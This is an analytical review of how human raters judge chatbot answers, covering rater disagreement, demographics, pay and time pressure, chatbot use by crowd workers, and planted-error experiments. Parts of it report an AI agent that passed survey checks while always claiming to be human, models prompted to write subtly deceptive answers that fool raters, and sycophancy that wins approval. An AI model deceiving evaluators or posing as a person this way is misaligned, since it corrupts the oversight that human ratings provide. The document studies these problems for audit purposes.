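Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not mistakes. They are probably right about requests like these, but they inferred the causes by reading the answers and didn't ask the annotators. To test their categories of causes, three of the researchers separately classified new examples, and they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

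A mistake can also look like a matter of taste. Suppose one rater prefers a short recipe for bleach and vinegar, and another prefers a longer answer that warns about chlorine gas. Someone reading the two votes might reasonably conclude that the raters disagree about length. An auditor could check by telling both raters about the gas and asking them again. If the first rater changes her mind, she had made a mistake. If she still wants the shorter answer, perhaps because she finds warnings patronizing, the raters differ in values, and the auditor has to decide whether a safety evaluation should defer to her preference.

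### Country, age and other group differences

Most rating studies include little information about the raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is an exception, because it links ratings to profiles of 1,500 crowd workers born in 75 countries. The participants talked with 21 models about topics of their choice, and the researchers encouraged them to discuss their values or a controversial issue. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and participants rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

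Model rankings depended on where participants lived and what they talked about. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr-7B did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

Part of a regional shift in the rankings may come from who happened to take part, since the top ten models changed places a good deal when the researchers drew random samples of 100 participants. Each conversation has only one rater, but the researchers found clusters of nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", and people's preferences still differed within them.

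Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, has run a much larger comparison called HUMAINE. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports the results from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, who compared 28 models. Prolific recruited participants by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and each held the same conversation with two anonymous models side by side. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

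Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 German and American raters for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026). The raters scored answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities. Only age had a significant effect on helpfulness ratings, with people aged 51 to 60 giving lower ratings than those aged 18 to 30. Men rated answers as less toxic and less stereotyped than women did, and conservatives and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals and white participants did. A panel balanced well enough to rate helpfulness may therefore still give skewed ratings of harm.

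DICES-350 is probably the best dataset for separating differences between groups of raters from differences between prompts, because all its raters judged the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, a person had tried to draw Google's LaMDA chatbot into unsafe replies. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) analysed the ratings of 104 people. For each group, they divided how much its members agreed with each other by how much they agreed with everyone else. A ratio above 1 suggests that the group shares a view that outsiders don't.

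The ratio was significant for Latine raters and for several combinations of race and gender, but not for any group defined by age or gender alone. White men had the highest ratio, at 1.26, mostly because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Theirs was also the only ratio that remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing many groups. But the sample included only nine white men, which is too few to conclude much about white men in general.

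Even where groups differ on average, their members disagree a lot with one another. In Ali and colleagues' data, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) used DICES to measure how closely each rater's judgments correlated with those of OpenAI's GPT-4. These correlations had a standard deviation of 0.107 across all raters, and between 0.075 and 0.132 within groups of the same race and gender. If race and gender explained much of the variation, it should have been smaller within the groups. Movva and colleagues suggest looking at other characteristics, such as whether a rater has experienced harm online.

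An auditor can't treat one older Black woman's rating as the view of older Black women in general. She needs many raters from each group to estimate the group's average rating, and even then few members' ratings may be close to that average.

### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues also tested whether these differences carry over into models. They trained seven language models on the ratings of women or men, liberals or conservatives, and white or Black participants, using equal amounts of data from each group, and scored the results with GPT-4o-mini. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity on the study's scale than those trained on men's. Scores for emotional awareness were about 0.05 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and on white participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

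These effects are real but small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. It is also unclear which models are better. Conservative and Black participants had seen more emotional awareness in the original answers, so they may define it differently, and GPT-4o-mini's scoring may be closer to how liberal and white participants judge it. Its scores matched human experts' judgments 85% of the time, but the groups didn't rate the models trained on their ratings, which is the only way to find out whether, for example, Black users prefer a model trained on Black participants' ratings.

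The researchers then compared ways of combining ratings when several people had scored the same answer. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging them by 0.229, and taking a majority vote by 0.158. Using only answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039. The amount of data probably explains part of the difference, because raters gave different scores to about 85% of the answers, and requiring full agreement discards all of those. But averaging leaves one label per answer, as a majority vote does, and it worked nearly as well as keeping every rating. A majority vote therefore seems to discard useful information about how far apart the ratings were.

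### What to do with disagreement

A majority vote gives an auditor one label per item, which is convenient and often good enough for ranking models, but it makes a 3–2 split look the same as a unanimous vote. Zhang and colleagues trained preference models on majority labels and found that the models favoured one answer about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where people agreed. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out the items with high disagreement, so anyone auditing with it would have seen less disagreement than there was among the raters.

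A choice that suits most people can also leave a minority worse off. In one PRISM experiment, the researchers let random groups of participants choose a model for everyone. When the group consisted of 100 white Americans, its choice suited the population as a whole slightly better than the choice of a representative group of 100, but it suited non-white participants worse. No model in the US sample was a majority favourite. When participants compared the most popular model with three others, it came top 45% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance.

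Changing how ratings are combined doesn't necessarily resolve disagreement between raters. In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared ways of combining safety labels from a diverse group of raters. They report that the methods failed to remove contradictions between the labels, and that combining labels erased differences between people grouped by several traits at once, such as race and gender.

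Hiring more raters per item reduces random error. In the version of DICES that Movva and colleagues used, a typical rater's judgments had a correlation of 0.51 with the average of all 112 raters, while the average of three raters had a correlation of 0.72. When the researchers split the group randomly in half, the two halves' averages had a correlation of 0.95, so an average over that many raters measures this pool's opinion very precisely.

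Adding raters doesn't ensure that the majority is right. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of missing the danger in an answer. A majority of three will miss it 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 will miss it about 98% of the time. Extra raters also leave less money for rating other answers. Five raters on each of 1,000 answers cost about the same as one rater on each of 5,000, and the larger sample may be more useful when dangerous answers are rare.

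The auditor could also report the distribution of votes instead of a winner. This preserves the vote of the lone rater who noticed the chlorine, so the auditor can send that answer to a chemist. Reviewing every answer with at least one flag would catch more dangerous answers, but if each rater wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, five raters acting independently will send 23% of the safe answers to review.

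A distribution from a few raters is also very imprecise. If one rater in five objects, the share of the whole pool that would object could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 72%. The distribution also doesn't show whether the objector knew something the others didn't or had stopped paying attention. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to separate disagreement worth keeping from disagreement that comes from poor training.

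Demographically stratified panels such as HUMAINE address a different weakness, the mismatch between raters and users. Petrova and colleagues estimate a baseline score for each model and adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, then weight the groups by their share of the census population. An auditor can see the overall ranking and which groups would have ranked the models differently. Prolific sells access to panels like this one, so it has an interest in showing that they matter, but it has released the data for others to check.

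The method adds separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, so it could miss differences that appear only in particular combinations of these, and DICES found several differences of that kind. HUMAINE also didn't stratify by gender or education. Dividing even a large panel into groups soon leaves little data in each. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a later version of HUMAINE with 174,000 votes on 33 models, but keeps only 15 of the models so that each group has enough comparisons between them. After that cut, the smallest ethnic group has 1,392 votes, or about 13 for each pair of models.

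For a safety audit, HUMAINE's ties matter more than its rankings. Participants called a tie in only 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. Participants chose their own topics, and health, sport, technology and cooking were among the most common, so most conversations probably gave the models little chance to do anything dangerous. That may explain the ties, though the models might also be equally safe. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing safety in purpose-built scenarios, with requests for high-stakes advice or conversations on sensitive subjects.

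## Who does the rating: surveys and fieldwork among raters

Readers of a published win rate usually can't find out who cast the votes. In 2022 Anthropic did publish a profile of its crowd workers, of whom 68% were white, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's education. For Claude 3, two years later, the company wrote that it used "several data work platforms" to engage and manage its workers, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of how developers collect such data.

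Other companies are no more open. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes an investigation by the Dutch nonprofit SOMO, which traced at least 30 platforms that supply data workers to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The platforms often hide the client's name from workers and make them sign non-disclosure agreements. Most of the public evidence about raters therefore comes from interviews, job adverts and surveys of workers.

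### Recruitment and pay

The best-documented group rates Google's AI products for GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi. Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers for a September 2025 Guardian article, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli reprints in full (Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*). GlobalLogic started with 25 "super raters" in 2023, many of them teachers. One was Ricardo Levario, who had just left elementary schools when a recruiter looking for teachers wrote to him on LinkedIn (Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*). The company later had almost 2,000 super raters, including writers and physics PhDs, but layoffs in 2025 cut its whole rating workforce to roughly 1,500.

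Workers told Bansal that pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for super raters. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* gives $28 to $32 for the early full-time super raters and $18 to $22 for people GlobalLogic later hired through other contractors. It also reports an allegation that the company was replacing experienced raters with these lower-paid ones. If so, differences between Google's 2023 and 2025 ratings could reflect the change in raters as well as the change in models.

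Pay varies far more across countries and professions. Scale AI's platform Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States, $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania, and $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports these figures from an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada. Outlier's terms also let it close an account without notice and for any reason, which gives raters a motive to choose whatever they think the reviewer wants.

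The platform Mercor says it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. Applicants first sit a video interview with an AI avatar that analyses their speech patterns as well as their answers, and they complain that the results make no sense. Anthropic once assumed that good writers would be good judges of answers, and assuming the same of people who speak well to an avatar seems at least as speculative.

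### Time, unfamiliar subjects and pressure to agree

One GlobalLogic rater told Bansal that she had 15 minutes per task, down from 30, to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined in 2024, was first told that quality mattered more than speed. Two months later, she says, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". A freelancer on another platform told Bianet that the client cut the time for each task and that she wasn't paid for any task that ran over. Under that rule, a rater who takes time to look up a doubtful claim can lose the pay for the task.

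Raters also have to work on subjects they don't know. Jackson-Artis had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, and a colleague had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics for accuracy. Until December 2024, raters could skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise. Google then told contractors working on its Gemini chatbot to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Those notes would be very useful to an auditor, who should discount such ratings but couldn't otherwise identify them.

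These complaints are common in the one sizeable survey, AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which covers 160 data workers in the United States and adds 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour. Some 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they had inadequate training, and more than half of those given an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. A union that organizes these workers helped run the survey, and people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. The respondents also include people who rate search results. The 87% is therefore a poor estimate for chatbot raters as a whole, but the survey makes it unlikely that Bansal happened to find ten unusual cases.

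Two practices at GlobalLogic affect how its ratings should be interpreted. First, when raters disagreed, they met to settle on an answer, and one worker said that "the more domineering of the two bullied the other". Casilli told the Guardian that such meetings can improve accuracy but that confident or highly motivated people may sway the result. Agreement measured after the meeting is therefore weak evidence of what two people would conclude independently. Second, the rating rules change. From early 2025, according to workers and a document the Guardian saw, a model could repeat a slur without committing a safety violation if the user had used it first. Google says its hate-speech policy has not changed. But if raters apply a looser rule than they did a year earlier, the count of violations can fall even though the model is the same.

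Google also says that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, bad ratings would mislead Google about the quality of its own product.

Researchers can still only infer how much the working conditions harm the ratings. Workers and reporters have documented the short deadlines and unfamiliar subjects, but none of their accounts compares hurried and unhurried ratings of the same answers. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) followed 7 internal annotators and 40 from an annotation company, and says only that the pay structure may have affected quality. The two groups also differed in age and experience. A better test would be cheap. Researchers could plant errors in a set of answers, give half the raters 15 minutes and the other half 30, and count the errors each group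 finds. The extra time would very likely affect fact-checking, but it might make little difference to judgments of tone or clarity.

### Crowd workers who use chatbots

A hurried rater with an unfamiliar question can simply ask a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early attempt to find out how many crowd workers do this. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarize abstracts from a medical journal in about 100 words. They then trained a classifier to detect machine-written summaries, using human summaries from before ChatGPT and summaries they had generated with ChatGPT. It classified 99% of test examples correctly.

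The researchers collected 46 summaries from 44 workers. The classifier marked 21 of them (46%) as synthetic at an ordinary threshold and 15 (33%) at a very strict one, hence the widely quoted range of 33% to 46%. With so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals run from 20% to 61%. Keystroke logs gave the classifier some support, since it marked as human all five summaries that contained no pasted text.

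A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), found that about 30% of workers used language models when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to, or disabling copy and paste to make it harder, cut that by about half. But the summaries by workers who had been asked not to use a model were worse in one respect, because they contained fewer essential keywords.

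More recent figures are rougher. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) report in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. This doesn't prove they used a chatbot, although one answer contained the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers, most often to evaluate model outputs. Of those 100, 44 had seen signs of language-model use. Most of the 44 excluded the suspect answers, but 13.6% kept some in their data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using generative AI to fill in the survey.

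All of these studies concern written text, whereas a pairwise comparison needs only a click, so workers may not bother to consult a chatbot for it. But comparing two long research reports properly takes a quarter of an hour, and a chatbot will give a verdict with reasons in seconds.

If raters let a chatbot decide for them, the auditor gets a model's opinion labelled as a person's. Suppose people are evenly split between models A and B, but 30% of votes come from a chatbot that picks A 80% of the time. A then wins 59% of the vote and leads by about 63 Elo points, entirely because of the chatbot. The chatbot might favour A because their writing styles are similar, or because the same company trained them. Adding raters who consult the same chatbot doesn't help, and it will increase agreement among raters, which the auditor may take as a sign of quality.

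Developers differ on whether raters may use language models. The vendors that supplied annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* took measures to stop them from doing so. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on preference models, annotators could consult a search engine or leading chatbots, and the researchers had models check many of the more objective comparisons in advance. This help can improve ratings, since a rater who doesn't know that bleach and vinegar give off chlorine might learn it from a chatbot. But a rater who sees the model's verdict first may simply accept it, and she will probably miss any danger that the chatbot misses.

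An auditor who allows such help should at least record it and make sure it doesn't come from the model under test or closely related models. She could also measure how the help influences ratings by borrowing the design of *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), in which one group of crowd workers labelled text unaided while others reviewed labels suggested by a language model.

### Automated respondents

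A chatbot can also replace the rater. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completed online surveys while posing as an invented person. It passed standard attention checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials and always claimed to be human when asked. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person.

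Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that finishing one survey is much easier than remaining on a platform that tracks each participant's identity, devices and behaviour over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code. The journal rejected their reply, and one author works for Prolific while another used to advise it. Their distinction is still fair, and it leaves open how many agents take part in practice.

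Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave 12 detection tests to AI agents and to 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that caught many agents and hardly any people. They then ran the survey on seven platforms. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of the five tests.

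| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's failure rate was not significantly higher than that of the people tested in person. Some failures elsewhere may have come from people who pasted their answers, so these figures are not counts of AI agents. A preprint funded by Prolific found even less. Its detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports Westwood's objection that outsiders can't verify this, because Prolific hasn't let them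 use the detector. The flagged responses were so poor that the preprint's lead author suspects they came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

Both studies found Mechanical Turk to be by far the worst source. Anthropic's comparisons from Mechanical Turk predate ChatGPT, so this particular problem doesn't affect them. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

Zhang and colleagues also commissioned an agent from someone who knew all their tests. It always passed the four it attempted, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. The researchers reasonably conclude that nobody would make money this way from surveys. But rating work pays better. A super rater on $21 an hour earns nearly $8 in that time, so an agent with similar costs would make a profit if it could get and keep the job.

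### What the checks catch

Attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular option, catch people who aren't reading. They weren't designed to detect language models, which follow instructions very well. They may not even be the best way to detect careless people. In the studies behind *Careless responding detection revisited*, statistics based on the pattern of a person's answers sometimes did this better than absurd questions added to the survey as checks.

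Gold questions are questions whose right answer the researcher already knows. In a rating task, a gold question might pair a correct answer with a copy containing a planted error. Unlike attention checks, gold questions can expose a rater who is guessing or who lacks the knowledge for the task. But a rater who uses a good chatbot will pass most of them. They also work only where there is a right answer, so they can't show whether a rater's preferences on matters of taste are her own.

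Keystroke checks look for pasted text or unnaturally fast, even typing. They were the most effective test Zhang and colleagues tried, flagging every commercial agent working alone and none of the people tested in person. When a human helped the agent, they caught 63% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent. Pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use, because 41 of Veselovsky's 46 summaries involved some, often of phrases from the original abstract. Keystroke checks also don't work when the rater only clicks, so it helps to ask for a written explanation with each choice. A rater can still avoid detection by reading a chatbot's answer on her phone and typing it out in her own words.

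Identity checks make it harder to run many accounts, but someone other than the registered owner may be using a verified account. The psychologist Leib Litman found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker IDs on Facebook. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, he says that apparent bots are often people abroad who speak little or no English. They would pass a test designed to detect AI, but their choices between two English answers would be almost useless as helpfulness ratings.

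The platform figures suggest that recruiting through a well-managed pool reduces the number of automated respondents, and for most audits that is enough reason to use one. There is less evidence that it improves judgment. OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with one another no more often than its unscreened ones, and GlobalLogic's raters, who were hired for their education and closely supervised, still had to assess subjects they knew nothing about.

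## Experiments on what makes raters prefer an answer

Researchers can test what raters reward and what they overlook by planting an error in an answer or changing its tone, then seeing how the ratings change. Ordinary votes are harder to interpret, because a model that writes more confidently than another may also be more accurate. Several well-known experiments from 2023 used models that are now obsolete, but their main findings are about the raters.

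### Planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write six kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions. One kind was correct, three had factual errors (one minor, several minor or several major), and two had spelling or grammatical mistakes. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers read all the answers and edited any that lacked the intended faults.

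They then paid 377 Mechanical Turk workers to compare the answers in pairs. All the workers were in the United States and had near-perfect records on the site. Twenty "experts" judged a sample of 200 pairs, though their only stated qualification was a master's degree from an English-speaking country. GPT-4 also judged the pairs. The table gives Elo scores for seven of the 12 versions, all about 100 words long except the last.

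| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Correct, but half the length | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |

Crowd workers ranked the correct answer first, so they weren't choosing at random. But several major errors lowered an answer's rating by only 66 points, which implies that the correct version would beat it about 59% of the time. Among experts, the same errors lowered the rating by 270 points, which implies that the correct version would win about 83% of the time.

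The major errors were obvious. For example, raters didn't need to look anything up to fault an answer about coping with stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Inattentive workers probably explain part of the result, because random clicks pull all the scores together, but they can't explain all of it. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 121 points with the crowd workers and 133 with the experts, so the two groups responded to length about equally. Only their responses to factual errors differed so much. A worker can see how long an answer is without reading it, but has to read it to find a factual error. Grammatical mistakes lowered the score by 76 points with the crowd workers, about as much as the major errors did, so the workers had read something, though they seem to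 have skimmed.

As a result, crowd workers rated a long answer with several major errors 55 points higher than a short correct one, while the experts rated the short correct one 137 points higher. According to Wu and Aji's abstract, answers with factual errors did better than short or ungrammatical ones, but among the experts this was clearly true only of answers with a single minor error. The expert scores are rough, since each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons.

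### Errors that an overall score leaves out

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied errors that models had made without being told to. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most from four language models and the rest from existing datasets. One group of workers from Prolific scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked which of ten kinds of error, if any, it contained. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

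Refusing a reasonable request lowered raters' scores most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request, such as a summary that changes what the article said, lowered them much less. Harmful content had no measurable effect, but it appeared in fewer than 1% of texts, so an auditor can't learn from the experiment how raters would treat it.

The small effect of factual errors has several possible explanations. The people giving overall scores may not have cared about the errors or noticed them. The people marking errors may also have marked the wrong texts, which would hide the connection between errors and scores even if the scorers cared a great deal.

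An attention check in the same study supports this last explanation. The researchers showed workers a model's answer to one request as if it were the answer to another. Such an answer is off topic but no more likely to be false, and the researchers had told workers to judge the facts regardless of the request. Workers still marked these answers as factually wrong more often. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people's first impression of an answer affects which errors they think it has.

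### Confident and hesitant answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers by giving five models a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or unsure, or to use complex or simple language. They collected 1,500 answers. Crowd workers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves for comparison. The table shows the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

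| Instruction to the model | Marked by crowd workers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the workers found fewer. The researchers' percentages are imprecise because each comes from only about 50 to 60 answers, and the researchers weren't ideal judges because they knew the hypothesis. But the two groups would have to be very wrong in opposite directions for the pattern to disappear. Complex language had no comparable effect on the workers.

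This could badly mislead an auditor. If a developer changed only the hidden instruction, from "cautious" to "authoritative", the error rate measured by crowd workers would fall by about two-thirds, while the rate measured by the researchers would roughly double.

Raters also gave higher overall scores to assertive answers, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality. This correlation is weaker evidence of a bias, because the instruction to sound unsure made some answers worse, and raters had good reason to score those lower. The instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin but could explain how to make regular gin.

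Crowd workers' ordinary choices show some of the same preferences. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's dataset and had GPT-4 compare them on 23 features. They estimated that no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that helped most, and an authoritative tone helped even more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped, but GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, and it may have made the same mistakes as the workers.

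In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) report that the human choices in training datasets are biased against expressions of uncertainty. If models hedge more on questions they answer badly, some of this bias is justified. Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment on reliance rather than preference. They asked 25 people very hard trivia questions about capital cities and showed them only the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I'm certain it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

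Participants relied on answers with confident openings nearly 90% of the time, and on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is" about as often. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. This is sensible if the model hedges when it should, but the models of 2023 were bad at this. When they expressed certainty on multiple-choice questions, they were wrong 47% of the time.

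A hedge can make an answer more useful but less popular with raters. An auditor could test whether raters penalize the hedge itself by showing some of them an answer with a warranted "I'm not sure" and others the same answer without it. Any difference in score would come from those words. Such a penalty would favor a model that states a guess as fact, even though that model would be less honest.

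### Persuasive falsehoods

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether raters can recognise a false answer written to be convincing. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as "sound can travel through a vacuum". About half came from the TruthfulQA benchmark and a podcast on health fads, and GPT-4 suggested the rest. For each misconception, a model wrote one paragraph refuting it and another defending it. Five crowd workers then chose the better answer to a user who had stated the misconception. The workers had passed two rounds of screening, but the researchers told them not to check facts with outside sources.

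Across these 1,330 judgments, workers tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The paper plots the human results without stating the percentages. Its most striking figures are for the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. This model preferred the false paragraph to a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", for 95% of the misconceptions, and to a full refutation for 45% of the hardest ones. The crowd workers never saw the bare corrections.

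The setup favoured the false answers. The model that wrote them was told to deceive people subtly, and the researchers used a preference model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. They describe no such selection for the refutations. The experiment therefore tests how well raters do against a capable system that is trying to fool them. Most false answers are less persuasive, so raters might do better with them. But this case matters to an auditor worried about a model's intent, because a misaligned model might well choose its words to win approval.

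The decline with difficulty is less certain than it looks. Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave each misconception of being true, which was below 5% for 84% of them. Most of the range therefore covers small differences between claims that Claude 2 rated very unlikely. Some of the misconceptions are also debatable, such as the claim in the hardest group that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking. The researchers concede that some of their statements may be factual, so workers who preferred the "false" answer may sometimes have been right.

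The workers were judging what to tell somebody else, so experiments in live conversation are still needed to test whether people reward a model for agreeing with their own mistaken beliefs.

### Length and detail

In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, overall scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. This is a correlation, and the longer answers may have scored higher because they were better. Wu and Aji controlled the length directly, but GPT-4 probably had to leave something out to answer a question in 50 words instead of 100. Raters who preferred the longer version may have wanted the missing information.

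In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate length from quality. They had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief, and told it to be excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and depth of analysis. When 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience compared two versions, they chose the one written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time.

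The better versions were also longer. The researchers therefore regenerated the worse version in a sample of pairs to make it the longer one, and brought lawyers back for 300 comparisons. From the change in the lawyers' choices, the researchers estimate that length was associated with about 11 of the 17 percentage points of the lawyers' advantage over chance, or about 66%. The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better version as much as being shorter hurts it.

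Even experienced professionals may depend heavily on length when choosing between two competent answers. But Yang and colleagues do not call all of this bias, because a legal answer that covers unusual cases and alternative readings has to be longer. To test whether raters prefer length or information, researchers could add repetition to one copy of an answer and a useful warning of the same length to another.

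Language models that act as judges also favour longer answers, possibly more than people do. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a dataset of human choices between long answers, examined 419 cases in which GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice. In 248 of them (59%), GPT-4o picked a longer answer over a concise one that people preferred. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied model judges on medical questions and found that, on one set of questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better.

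Neither result shows how much people care about length, and developers who try to remove length bias from preference models face the same uncertainty. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a method for removing this bias, but its limitations section leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length and includes the observation that people often favour detailed answers. If they have good reasons for this, removing the whole effect of length would also remove part of what they value.

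### Attribute scores, error marking and sources

Wu and Aji proposed asking judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This much improved GPT-4's judgments. When GPT-4 judged answers overall, it scored a long answer with several minor errors 110 points above a short correct one. When it judged accuracy alone, it scored the short correct answer 165 points higher than the long one.

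Asking about accuracy separately did little to help the crowd workers. Their accuracy scores were 963 for a short correct answer and 955 for a short answer with several major errors. A separate question can stop a judge from excusing a known error because of good style, as GPT-4 may have done, but it doesn't help workers who haven't noticed the error.

In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers compared some answers directly and scored others against rubrics, lists of specific points that a good answer should contain and faults that it should avoid. The version with the better instructions was rated higher only 54.2% of the time with rubrics, compared with 66.9% in direct comparisons. Scoring an answer also took longer, a median of 4.7 minutes against 1.9 for a comparison.

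This doesn't clearly show that rubrics work worse than direct comparisons, because better instructions don't guarantee a better answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which the researchers used to check that the versions differed, preferred the excellent one to the good one only 69 times out of 100. The difference in length also seems to have helped direct comparisons. The rubrics may have missed real differences in quality, or correctly given little credit for extra words. They do at least show an auditor which points an answer missed, unlike a vote for one answer over another.

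Another possible remedy is to have raters mark specific errors before they give an overall score. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, raters who marked errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than the scores of raters who hadn't looked for errors. The researchers attribute this to priming. But the same person marked the errors and scored the text, so a first impression could have influenced both. The effect on each model's average score was small, at most 0.13 points on the five-point scale, though the top two models swapped places.

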